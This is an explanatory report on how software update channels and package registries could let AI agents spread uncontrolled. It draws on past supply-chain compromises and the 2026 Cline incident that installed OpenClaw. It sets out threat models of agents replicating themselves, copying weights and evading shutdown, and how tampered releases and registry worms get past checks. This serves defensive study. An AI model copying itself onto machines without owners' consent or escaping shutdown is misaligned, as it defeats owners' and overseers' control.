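# Software update channels as a pathway for the uncontrolled spread of AI agents

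## How updates reach a machine and what an AI agent is made of

A software update is a new version of a program that replaces the one already on a machine. Phones, laptops and servers fetch many updates automatically, because owners who had to approve each one would leave known security holes open for months. An update channel is the whole path by which new versions reach machines that already trust the supplier. Whoever controls a popular channel can put new code on a very large number of computers at once. Intruders have exploited this through supply-chain compromises, in which they tamper with software before it reaches users, who then install the altered version from a source they trust.

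An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Because an agent is partly or wholly software, it can travel through an update channel like any other program. A vendor can send one deliberately, or an intruder can insert one without authorization. A more speculative worry is that an agent could send out copies of itself. Whether those copies could spread beyond anyone's control depends on which checks an update must pass between the developer and the user's machine, and on what an agent needs to keep running after it arrives.

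### From source code to installed program

When a company fixes a bug in its note-taking app, a developer changes the source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a shared repository. At this step the company trusts everyone with permission to change the code, as well as whoever runs the repository. The usual check is that a second developer reads the change before it goes in. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for supply-chain security, lists a known failure for most steps of the update path. The example for this step is SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with repository access added code that redirected cryptocurrency to themselves, a change that a second reader could have caught.

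A build system then turns the source code into the file that users will install. It also pulls in dependencies, which are components written by other people, so the company has to trust those people as well as the build machine. This step is checked less, because reviewers read source code and hardly anyone reads the finished file. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders planted a tool on the build platform that added malicious behavior during each build, and a reviewer looking only at the source would have seen nothing wrong. A provenance attestation, a signed record of which source code and build system produced a file, helps to address this problem, but it is only as trustworthy as the build platform that issues it.

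Code signing comes next. It attaches a cryptographic signature that ties the file to the holder of a key. Users' machines can then confirm that the file has not changed since the key holder signed it. Signing follows the build, so a file compromised earlier still gets a valid signature.

The company now publishes the file by uploading it to a server. At this step the account is checked rather than the file, with a password or token and perhaps a second factor or human approval. At Codecov, which makes tools for testing code, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage area from which customers downloaded directly, without needing to change the source code.

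An updater on the user's machine periodically checks for a newer version and downloads any it finds, often from a mirror or delivery network that holds copies. The user then has to trust the mirror's operator as well. SLSA mentions a researcher who ran mirrors for several popular package registries and could have used them to distribute malicious packages. A well-made updater guards against this by checking the file's signature or comparing its digital fingerprint with the expected one.

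Installation is often the step that requires the least from the machine's owner. Updaters commonly run with administrator rights. For example, Microsoft says that the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, which gives access to its AI assistant and agents, installs automatically in the background for the whole system, so people who share a device get the app even if they never had it before.

Nearly all of these checks establish only that the file is the one the supplier meant to release. They don't establish whether the supplier should have released it, and the SLSA specification explicitly does not address organizations that produce malicious software on purpose.

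### Updaters, stores and registries

With a vendor's own updater, one company writes the program, signs it, hosts it and decides when to release it. With an app store, a second company distributes the program and can refuse it or withdraw it later. A program may use both. Microsoft's Copilot app updates through both the Microsoft Store and a built-in updater, which fetches new versions from Microsoft's delivery network when the store is unavailable, so an organization that blocks the store does not block the updates.

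A package registry is a public store, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, from which developers' tools download software components automatically. Developers mostly don't know the people who publish the packages they install. Installing one package can also bring in many others, since each has dependencies of its own, and the developer may have looked at only the first. Under SLSA, users rely on a small number of secure build platforms instead of the many thousands of developers with upload rights. This suits open-source software, where a tool can match a package to its public source. A vendor's closed program usually has no public source to match, so the customer has to decide how much to trust the vendor.

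Installing software often involves running code as well as copying files into place. A conventional installer is itself a program. On npm, packages can carry install scripts, small programs that the npm tool used to run automatically when it installed a package. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling parts of a package for the particular machine, and GitHub, which runs npm, acknowledges that several popular packages rely on them. But they also let malware run as soon as a developer's tool installed a package, before anyone had started the program that used it.

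GitHub announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that npm would stop running install scripts from dependencies, and stop compiling their machine-specific parts, unless the developer's project explicitly allows it. It released the change that July (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Malicious code can still run later, when somebody starts the program that contains it, but the change removes the fastest way for it to run. This gives some protection against attackers who depend on speed.

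### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, is a useful example because several research groups have examined it closely. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, installed it on a virtual machine, gave it tasks, and compared disk images from before and after each action to see what the agent left behind. Four parts of OpenClaw matter for the question of spread.

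The first component is the agent framework, the ordinary program that calls the model, runs its tools and stores its memory. *ASTELD* (2026) classifies OpenClaw's framework as a monolithic daemon, meaning a single process that runs continuously. It receives messages from services such as Telegram or WhatsApp, passes them to the model, and carries out the actions the model chooses, which can include running commands on the machine. Updaters and registries handle it like any other software package, and it is available on npm.

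An agent also has identity files, small plain-text files that hold its instructions, character and memory. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes several, including one for operating instructions, another for persona, tone and boundaries, and an optional one for long-term memory. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the framework gives the model the contents of these files on every turn. OpenClaw's documentation has a short section on moving them to a new computer. This is convenient for users, but it also means that the files that distinguish one agent from another are the easiest part of an agent to copy.

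Credentials are the keys and tokens that let the agent use a model provider or a messaging account. OpenClaw stores them outside the folder of identity files and warns users not to include secrets when they back up that folder. A copy of the identity files alone therefore cannot act until a person or program supplies it with working accounts.

The last part is the model, which is designed to be replaceable. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes an interface that lets a user swap models without changing the rest of the program. The choices include hosted models, which run on their provider's servers and which the agent reaches through an account or key, and local models, which run on hardware the user controls. OpenClaw's *Common recipes* gives setups for both, including one in which the framework automatically finds a model on the same machine.

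Whether an agent calls a hosted model or carries its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) strongly affects who can stop it. An agent that calls a hosted model depends on the provider at every step. If the provider cancels the key, the framework and identity files stay on the disk, but they have no model to drive them until someone gives the agent another key or another model. An agent that carries its own weights does not depend on a provider in this way, but it has far more data to copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) defines a full copy as prompts, weights and harness (the framework). The largest model copied in the study had about 119 gigabytes of weights and ran on two data-center graphics processors. The Claude and GPT models in the same study could not transfer their own weights, because the agents reached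 them only through their providers' servers.

Formal definitions of self-replication tend to describe agents that carry their own model weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires that an agent copy its model weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines without human supervision. A copy of OpenClaw that calls a hosted model would not qualify. It would still be an unwanted agent for the machine's owner, and a much smaller download, so a definition meant for update channels should not depend on whether the agent's weights are copied with it.

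The makers of a conventional program fix its components and can inspect them before release, whereas agents, as *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out, pick up documents, tools and code while they run. This limits the checks described above, because a signature on an agent's framework is no evidence about what the agent fetches later.

### What counts as uncontrolled proliferation

In this report, uncontrolled proliferation means that copies of an AI agent spread to machines whose owners did not agree to them, the copies keep running, and no party can remove them all. A case must meet all three conditions.

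An unwanted vendor feature can come close to meeting the first test. Microsoft resumed automatic installation of the Copilot app in June 2026, and Windows Latest (2026) reported that administrators who did not want it would have to opt out, with the European Economic Area exempt. On a company's machines the administrators act for the owner, so the result depends on whether not opting out counts as agreement. Even if it does not, the app clearly fails the third test, because a user can uninstall it and, according to Microsoft's documentation, the automatic installation happens only once.

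A less comfortable example is Google's Chrome browser, which downloads roughly four gigabytes of weights for Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the user's own computer, without prompting the user. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes how a reporter deleted the folder by hand and saw the file return several minutes later. A weights file does nothing until some program runs it, even though its return looks like persistence. The owner can also remove the model and stop it from coming back with a switch in Chrome's settings, as Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026) confirmed in August. One can object to how Chrome installs the model, as many people did, without calling it proliferation.

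A tampered release clearly meets the first test, because the owner agreed to the product and not to what somebody hid in it. It often meets the second as well. Whether it meets the third depends on the details. Withdrawing a bad version from a registry stops new downloads but deletes nothing from machines that already have it. A clean update replaces the tampered program, but not necessarily anything else that program installed. This matters in cases like the release of the coding tool Cline that put agent software on its users' machines. Still, the number of affected machines stops growing once the bad version is gone from the registry, and their owners can in principle clean them one by one.

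The number of copies of a self-spreading worm does not stop growing by itself. GitHub describes malware that enters through one project, steals the publishing credentials it finds there, and uses them to spread through other projects. Shai-Hulud is the best-known worm of this type. Durnas's *npm v12 delivers one of the biggest security improvements in years* lists it among the attacks that exploited install scripts. A registry's operator can halt a worm that spreads through the registry by deleting the infected packages and cancelling the stolen credentials, but this leaves the copies already on people's machines. Whether the worm passes the third test then depends on whether anyone can find and clean all of those copies. A worm that carried a model's weights and moved directly between servers would have no such operator to stop it, and Air and colleagues observe that defenders would have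 to disable every copy.

### Who might do the spreading

Four actors could put agents on machines through an update channel, and the defenses bear on them very differently.

A vendor that pushes an agent holds the signing key and the publishing account legitimately, so every technical check passes. The restraints on the vendor come from outside the channel: law, store rules, administrators who opt out, and customers who leave. An intruder must first obtain a credential, a key or access to the build machine, and most signing and account security measures exist to prevent that. Malware that spreads itself starts with an intruder but needs no one to pick the later targets, so a defense that relies on people noticing and responding may be too slow to stop it.

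The fourth actor is an AI agent acting on its own, without any person having intended the spread. Air and colleagues similarly distinguish worms that people deploy deliberately from what they call rogue agents. They think rogue agents face extra barriers, because an agent built on a leading company's model would have to get that model's weights out or find a substitute, and then find hardware able to run it. An agent that already works for a software team may have permission to publish through an update channel, so it would not need to steal a credential. It may also be hard to tell afterwards which actor was responsible. Gruber and Hilgert say the central problem in investigating such systems is separating what an agent did from what its user requested, knew or intended, and they regard it as unsolved.

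### Where the concern comes from

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of agents that spread by themselves to a "self-proliferation" model that Google DeepMind and other researchers proposed in May 2023. In that model, an AI system earns money, buys computing resources, copies and improves itself, and uses the larger group of agents to earn more.

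Most of the current discussion is based on a version from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangerous capabilities of AI systems. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, according to Air and colleagues' summary. Evading shutdown links the idea to the third test above. If a company can switch off its data center, an agent that copies itself a thousand times inside it is only a nuisance.

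When an agent calls a hosted model, the provider sees every call and can refuse the next one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR, therefore goes too far in claiming that monitoring calls to the model or shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. That may well be right for an agent with its own weights on scattered machines, but it is wrong for one that still relies on a hosted model.

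AI developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies over time. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy first listed autonomous replication among the capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, then demoted it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases.

METR now also uses a broader term, "rogue deployment", in its *Progress Report* (2026). The term means a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This definition is close to the first two tests but doesn't include the third, so a rogue deployment still counts as one even if an engineer finds it and shuts it down in an afternoon.

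## Past compromises of update channels and how far they reached

Since 2017, intruders have taken over the update channels of several widely used programs. The six cases below involved ordinary malware with no language model, but an agent hidden in an update would spread the same way. Investigators have worked out in some detail how many machines each tampered update reached and how long it went unnoticed.

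The table arranges the cases by the step that failed. "Exploited further" covers machines or customers where the intruders took further action after the tampered version arrived, such as installing a second program. Time to discovery runs from the first tampered release until somebody recognized it as malicious.

| Case | Step that failed | Received the tampered version | Exploited further | Time to discovery | Who noticed |
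|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion (2020) | Build system | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 customers | About eight months | FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim |
| CCleaner (2017) | Build system | 2.27 million users | 40 machines | Four weeks | Morphisec, a security company |
| M.E.Doc and NotPetya (2017) | Update server, and probably the source code | No count; about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the program | More than 2,000 companies in Ukraine, and others abroad | Ten weeks | The victims, when their machines stopped working |
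| ASUS Live Update (2018 to 2019) | Update server and signing certificate | 57,000 customers of one antivirus company; perhaps over a million people in all | No count; the attackers had a list of about 600 targets | About seven months | Kaspersky, an antivirus company |
| 3CX (2023) | Build system, by way of another company's tampered program | An unknown share of 600,000 customer organizations | Fewer than ten machines in one company's data | Four weeks at most | Several security companies |
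| XZ Utils (2024) | The maintainer's trust in a contributor | No count; mostly test versions of Linux | None known | Five weeks | One software engineer |

### Tampered builds at SolarWinds and CCleaner

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor their networks. Intruders planted a tool on the company's build platform. They never changed the source code repository, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. They were inside the company's systems by about January 2019 and made a test run that October. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly released updates containing their backdoor, a hidden program that gives an outsider remote access.

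People often misuse the best-known figure from the SolarWinds case, about 18,000 affected customers. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with the FBI and others, gave that figure but added that the intruders had gone further with far fewer customers. SolarWinds later explained that the figure came from its download records. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. The company estimated from a sample of internet lookup records that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers.

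SolarWinds had an interest in reporting a low number, but The Washington Times (2021) reported a similar one, nine federal agencies and 100 companies. Either figure is a little over half a percent of the customers who downloaded the update. The percentage is a poor measure of the harm because the affected organizations included parts of the US government.

Nobody noticed the Orion compromise for about eight months. FireEye detected intruders in its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds about the compromise, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) from GAO, the US Congress's auditing office. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, complained at a hearing that nobody had caught it before FireEye, despite the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort.

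The backdoor needed instructions from outside, and this weakness helped the defenders. Microsoft and other companies redirected its traffic away from the internet domain that the intruders used, aiming to make the malicious code ineffective wherever it remained without waiting for each customer to remove it.

CCleaner, made by Piriform, is a utility that removes unneeded files from Windows computers. Intruders got into Piriform's build server at some point between March 11 and July 4, 2017, according to Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018). Avast, an antivirus company, bought Piriform on July 18 without knowing about the intrusion. Piriform released a tampered version of CCleaner on August 15, and it reached 2.27 million users.

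That version could download a second malicious program onto machines the attackers chose. Avast's *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* (2017) told customers that the company believed this second stage had never run, which turned out to be wrong. Investigators then recovered the attackers' database from a backup server, so the final figures are unusually good. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) reports that 1,646,536 machines had contacted the attackers' server and 40 of them had received the second stage. Records are missing for 40 hours, so the true number could be somewhat higher.

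All 40 machines belonged to technology and telecommunications companies. The attackers looked through the machines that had made contact and adjusted their list of targets as they went. They seem to have stopped at 40 by choice, since no defense that Avast describes would have prevented them from sending the second stage to many more.

Morphisec's product blocked the tampered installer at customers' sites on August 20 and 21, within a week of the installer's release (Morphisec, 2017). The company began the investigation that brought the case to light only on September 11, after some customers shared their logs of the blocked attacks. During those three weeks, people without the product went on installing the tampered version.

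Morphisec told Avast about the tampering on September 12. On September 15, Avast and law enforcement took down the attackers' server, so nobody could direct the copies that remained. Avast also pushed a clean version to users automatically where it could. The free edition had no automatic updater, so Avast could only ask those users to upgrade, and 730,000 people still had the tampered version when Avast published its first account.

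### Update servers at M.E.Doc and ASUS

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that businesses use to deal with the Ukrainian tax system. *The MeDoc Connection* (2017), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, reports that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it. On June 27, 2017, an intruder used an administrator's stolen credentials to change the settings of M.E.Doc's update server so that it forwarded requests to a server the intruder controlled. Customers then received NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their files.

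The active phase of the M.E.Doc compromise lasted about three hours and twenty minutes, and Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organizations before or after it. It ended when the intruder restored the original settings, without anyone at M.E.Doc or elsewhere having shut it down. Ukraine's cyber police later confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in the country alone.

*Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak antivirus company ESET, found that besides controlling the server, the attackers had put a backdoor in at least three M.E.Doc updates, the earliest from April 14. M.E.Doc's customers had therefore been installing the backdoor for ten weeks before the attackers used it to destroy anything. ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have built the backdoor without access to the program's source code.

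NotPetya then spread far beyond the update channel, because it could copy itself between machines on the same network. Microsoft found that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine encountered it, and then saw infections in another 64 countries. The American drug company Merck used M.E.Doc in Ukraine. Merck said that about 10,000 of its machines worldwide were infected within ninety seconds, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*. The total eventually passed 40,000, according to the court summary in New Jersey Courts' *Merck & Co., Inc. et al. vs. ACE*.

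There is no reliable worldwide count of infected machines. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* gives fewer than 20,000, but Merck alone had twice that many. Presumably Microsoft could count only the machines that sent it data. Maersk's chairman said the Danish shipping company had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, according to SecurityWeek. However, a company that rebuilds everything will also rebuild some uninfected machines.

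NotPetya shows how a single installation through an update channel can lead to thousands of infections, but it was not uncontrolled proliferation in this report's sense. The copies wrecked the machines they ran on, so they could not run there for long, and Maersk cleared its whole network in ten days. To persist, a program would have to leave its host machine working, which would also give the machine's owner less reason to look for it.

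The attackers in the ASUS case took more care to stay hidden. ASUS, a large Taiwanese computer maker, installs Live Update on most of its computers to fetch new drivers and other software automatically. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) describes how the attackers distributed tampered versions of it between June and November 2018. They used ASUS's own update servers and signed the files with legitimate ASUS certificates, so they must have had access to more than the servers. Kaspersky thinks the valid signatures partly explain why the attack went undetected for so long.

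More than 57,000 Kaspersky users had installed a tampered version. Kaspersky could see only its own customers, and extrapolated from them that the attack may have reached over a million people. The attackers were targeting far fewer. Their malware carried a list of specific machines to look for, and Kaspersky extracted about 600 entries from more than 200 samples. The list may be incomplete, and how many of those machines the attackers went on to exploit is unknown. In a reply quoted in MCPmag's *Asus Supply Chain Attack* (2019), ASUS said only that the targets were a very small number of specific user groups.

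Kaspersky found the attack in January 2019, two months after it had ended, and informed ASUS on January 31. The M.E.Doc attackers had also finished before any defender intervened.

### How one compromise led to another at 3CX

3CX makes a desktop app for phone calls and video meetings. The attack on it began with a different program, X_Trader, which banks and their customers used for futures trading. Trading Technologies, which made X_Trader, retired it in April 2020 but kept it available on its website. According to Zetter's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*, hackers working for North Korea tampered with the retired program and, in November 2021, signed it with one of Trading Technologies' certificates. Between then and July 2022, 97 people downloaded it.

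One of the 97 was a 3CX employee, who put it on his personal computer. The hackers stole his work credentials from that computer, reached the servers where 3CX built its Windows and Mac apps, and added a backdoor to both apps. MITRE, an American research organization that keeps a public catalog of attacks, reports in *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) that more than 600,000 organizations used the app, with 12 million users between them. It adds that only some of those systems were affected.

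The second half of the attack was again highly selective. In the data behind Kaspersky's *3CX attack targeted cryptocurrency companies with Gopuram malware*, fewer than ten machines received the follow-on backdoor. Zetter found no evidence that the hackers had stolen any cryptocurrency before security companies exposed them on March 29, 2023. The tampered 3CX app had been available for at most four weeks by then, but the tampered X_Trader went unrecognized for well over a year and came to light only because the security company Mandiant was investigating 3CX.

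The X_Trader compromise involved only 97 downloads of a discontinued program, but one of them led to the compromise of a channel with 12 million users. How far a compromise spreads can depend more on whether a victim is able to publish software than on how many victims there are. Vendors also need to watch products they no longer sell for as long as people can still download them.

### A false contributor at XZ Utils

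The attackers described so far had to steal a credential or break into a server. In the case of XZ Utils, a file compression tool included in most versions of Linux, the attacker obtained publishing rights through persuasion. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained the project largely alone. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him useful fixes, while other accounts, which most investigators believe were fake, pressed him to share control. By 2023, Jia Tan could publish new versions.

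On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan published a release of the compression software XZ Utils that contained a backdoor. The backdoor could have given its operator access to a large number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and published a warning on March 29.

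By then the backdoored versions had reached mainly the testing and development editions of Linux distributions, which take new software earlier than the stable editions that most servers run. Nobody has counted the affected machines, and there is no confirmed case of anyone using the backdoor. It is hard to credit the update channel's checks with stopping it, because Jia Tan was an authorized maintainer with a genuine account, and the person who found the backdoor was investigating slow logins.

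Of the six cases, this one is probably the most similar to the situation of an AI agent that works for a software team and already has permission to publish.

### Worms in package registries

Worms in package registries now spread attacks from one supplier to the next automatically, whereas people did this by hand in the 3CX compromise. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) write in *Batten Down Your Packages* that SolarWinds and 3CX shaped the security industry's idea of a supply-chain compromise for years, while Google, where they work, has been tracking an increase in attacks on open source repositories.

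Such a worm steals a developer's publishing credentials and uses them to tamper with that developer's other packages. Most people who install packages don't publish any of their own, so the worm's growth depends on how many publishers it finds and how widely their packages are used.

The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm in September 2025. GitHub said it removed more than 500 compromised packages in response. A new wave followed in November.

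A variant called Mini Shai-Hulud began with packages related to the software company SAP in April 2026, and its largest wave came in May. On May 11, an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker had hijacked the project's own release process, so the packages carried valid provenance attestations. Compromised packages then appeared elsewhere on npm and on PyPI, including the French AI company Mistral's Python package.

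No person could review 84 releases in six minutes. Even a defender who responded within 15 minutes, which would be very quick, would have been too late to stop the attacker from publishing them all, but could still have reduced the number of people who installed the packages.

The same month, people who said they belonged to TeamPCP, the group that the security company Wiz blames for the TanStack attack, published the worm's source code. They invited others to modify it, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Several copycat campaigns followed, so arresting the original attackers could no longer end the problem.

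ChainDrop was one of these copycats. It began on August 4, 2026, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a developer who maintains keyv, a popular library for storing data. The published package counts differ a lot:

| Count for ChainDrop | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 430 | Compromised packages, in Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* |
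| At least 868 | Compromised packages, from the security company Aikido, as quoted by TechRadar |
| 1,381 | Compromised versions of those 868 packages, from the same source |

TechRadar's headline figure of over 1,300 packages is a mistake because it counts versions, and one package can have several malicious versions. The difference between 430 and 868 is harder to explain. Both figures appeared on August 5, while the worm was still spreading, so Muncaster may have had an earlier count. TechRadar's headline figure of over 600 packages for Mini Shai-Hulud may also count versions.

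The Tensorlake incident in October was much smaller. Tensorlake provides cloud services to developers, who use its npm package in their own programs. Early on October 7, someone added malicious files to the project's repository under a maintainer's name, and the project's release process published them a day later. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) links the incident to ChainDrop and describes one malicious version of one package, which was gone from the registry by the time the article appeared on October 8. The worm could still publish itself onward from any victim with the right credentials, so a small count on the first day is weak evidence that an incident will stay small.

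In the Tensorlake attack, the malicious files were visible in the repository for about a day before the release, and a second developer who read the change in that time could have stopped it. After the release, defenders identified the malicious version within a day, compared with eight months for SolarWinds.

#### Downloads and infections

News reports about ChainDrop often lead with two billion, the combined monthly installs of the affected packages. That figure measures the packages' popularity. It includes downloads of all their versions, and nearly all of those versions are clean. It also includes repeat downloads by automated systems that fetch the same package each time they build a program.

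Four packages account for most of the roughly 2 billion monthly downloads. Muncaster gives monthly figures of 565 million for flat-cache, 557 million for file-entry-cache and 29 million for cacheable, and a weekly figure of 127 million for keyv, or roughly 540 million a month. These add up to about 1.7 billion, which leaves only some 300 million for the hundreds of other packages. The 1.7 billion also includes double counting. In widely used versions, file-entry-cache depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv, so a developer who installs file-entry-cache adds one download to each of the three totals.

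Two billion installs a month is about 2.8 million an hour, so a tampered version that stays up for even an hour has many chances to spread. But only those who fetch the newest version in that hour would get it, and many projects stay on a fixed version. Estimating infections fairly would require knowing how long each malicious version was available and how many people downloaded it. Neither Muncaster nor TechRadar gives these figures or any count of infected machines.

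The press also overstated the reach of the 2017 CCleaner compromise. Avast complained that many articles implied two billion users were affected, because the program had been downloaded two billion times over its lifetime. The tampered version had reached 2.27 million users, about a thousandth of that number.

Aikido's researchers advise anyone who installed a malicious version to treat the machine as compromised even after removing the package, because the worm may already have sent off the credentials stored there. In the Tensorlake case, the malware could also stay on the machine without the package. The owner would normally cancel the stolen credentials next, but some variants could respond by destroying the owner's files.

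### Reach, speed and detection

An update channel can put unwanted code on a great many machines. Compromised updates to popular consumer programs such as CCleaner reached machines in the low millions, and those to Orion reached thousands of organizations that are normally hard to get into. The attackers then exploited only a small fraction of the victims, about one in 57,000 in the case of CCleaner. These low numbers are little comfort, because they mostly reflect what the attackers wanted. They were mainly spies and thieves looking for particular victims, and each additional machine they touched increased their risk of being noticed. NotPetya's operators, who wanted destruction, achieved it within an afternoon.

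The speed of spread varies for the same reason. An update channel can reach millions of machines within hours, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in July 2024 with no attacker involved. The SolarWinds intruders did not need that speed and spent more than a year preparing. A worm in a package registry has to spread quickly, because security companies now watch new packages closely and a malicious version may stay available for only a few hours.

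Outsiders found each of the six vendor and open source compromises in the first table before the supplier did, and the channel's own checks found none of them. FireEye was investigating a breach of its own network, Morphisec was reading customers' logs, and Freund was looking into a half-second delay. They were skilled, but they were also lucky to be in the right place. If Freund had been working on something else, the backdoor in XZ Utils could plausibly have reached stable releases of Linux distributions. The discovery times in the table probably understate how long discovery takes, because they come only from compromises that were eventually found.

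An AI agent that carries its own model weights can be far larger than the malware in past compromises. The main malicious file in the TanStack packages was 2.3 megabytes, while the weights of the largest model that Air and colleagues' agents copied were about fifty thousand times as large. An agent that consists of a framework and identity files and calls a hosted model is closer in size to ordinary malware. The past cases are therefore a reasonable guide to how that kind of agent could be delivered, but a poor guide for one that has to bring its weights along.

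What happens after delivery is less certain. The backdoors in Orion and CCleaner depended on servers that defenders could cut off, and an agent that calls a hosted model similarly depends on the model's provider. An agent that runs on its own copy of the weights would instead need powerful hardware, which most of the machines in these cases probably lacked.

The past cases also involved a lot of human work. The operator of the CCleaner attack logged in to the main control server 83 times, mostly on weekdays, and Avast guessed that the work was somebody's day job. An AI agent could perhaps do some of it. The CCleaner records don't show whether the operator's limited time helped keep the number of victims at 40 or the attackers wanted only those 40. An agent might exploit more victims in the first case but would make little difference in the second.

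These cases also provide no evidence on whether an AI agent would try to spread on its own initiative. People chose the first target in every case, and even the registry worms only repeated steps that a person had programmed.

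## Agent software installed through a tampered update

On February 17, 2026, an intruder tampered with an update to Cline, an open-source coding agent, so that it installed another agent, OpenClaw, the personal assistant described above. The intruder did little damage, but the case shows how far agent software can spread through an update channel and what happens to it once it is installed.

### The Cline release

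Developers use Cline as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, which they install from npm. Somebody without authorization used the project's npm publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the maintainers' advisory in a public vulnerability database, gives the release time as 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. The only change from the previous release was an added install script that made npm install OpenClaw as well. Cline still worked normally, so its users had little reason to suspect anything.

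The maintainers published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the tampered one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. Deprecating a version on npm attaches a warning to it but doesn't delete it. In *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, Plate (2026) noted that the tampered file was still available when he wrote the analysis for the security company Endor Labs.

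*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for another security company, StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads of the tampered version. That is roughly Cline's normal traffic, since Plate's figure of 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the incident averages about 4,650 every eight hours. The intruder didn't need to persuade anybody to install anything, because people and automated systems were already downloading Cline regularly.

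The headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which the Linux news site took from another blog, treats each of those downloads as a separate machine. As in the ChainDrop case, there were probably fewer machines than downloads. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. This is some independent evidence that the install script worked, and it confirms that OpenClaw reached some machines, but not how many.

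#### The missing attestation

StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had no provenance attestations, whereas earlier versions of Cline came from the project's automated build system and had them. Endor Labs' analysis software also detected both differences.

The evidence of tampering was public almost immediately, but the release stayed up for nearly eight more hours because nothing in the channel acted on it. Cline had started publishing with attestations but had not disabled the older method, which lets anyone with a valid token publish, and npm accepted releases made either way. If the downloads arrived at an even rate, just over 100 of the 4,000 came in the first 14 minutes, and the registry could have prevented nearly all the others by suspending the release at that first warning.

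Plate recommends that developers check for attestations before installing a new version. He admits that this is practical only for packages they choose themselves, not for the hundreds or thousands of dependencies that come with them. For those, he wants npm and similar tools to be able to refuse a version that lacks an attestation when earlier versions had one. This check would have stopped the Cline release, but not the TanStack attack three months later, in which the malicious packages carried valid attestations.

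#### A revocation that failed

After the incident, the maintainers revoked the token and moved npm publishing to builds with attestations. They had already tried to revoke it eight days earlier. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan reported a weakness in the project's automation on January 1, and nobody addressed the report until he made it public on February 9. Cline lost control of its publishing rights partly through an AI tool that handled public bug reports.

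After Khan went public, the maintainers removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes and began replacing their credentials. But they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They then checked an npm page listing the organization's tokens, which showed no active tokens because it didn't include the exposed token's type.

The maintainers did replace the tokens for the stores that distribute Cline's editor extensions, and this probably mattered more than anything else they did. Cline has since said that 11 million developers use its extension for VS Code, a popular code editor. Khan had warned that a malicious update to the extension would run for everyone who had automatic updates switched on. If the maintainers had made their mistake with one of those tokens instead, the intruder could have reached far more people than through the 4,000 downloads.

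### Installed, but probably not running

Nobody has publicly established who published the tampered version or why. Plate thought it had "more the character of a prank than a serious attack". Commenters on LWN also suspected a joke, or an attempt to inflate OpenClaw's installation figures. The maintainers rated the severity low.

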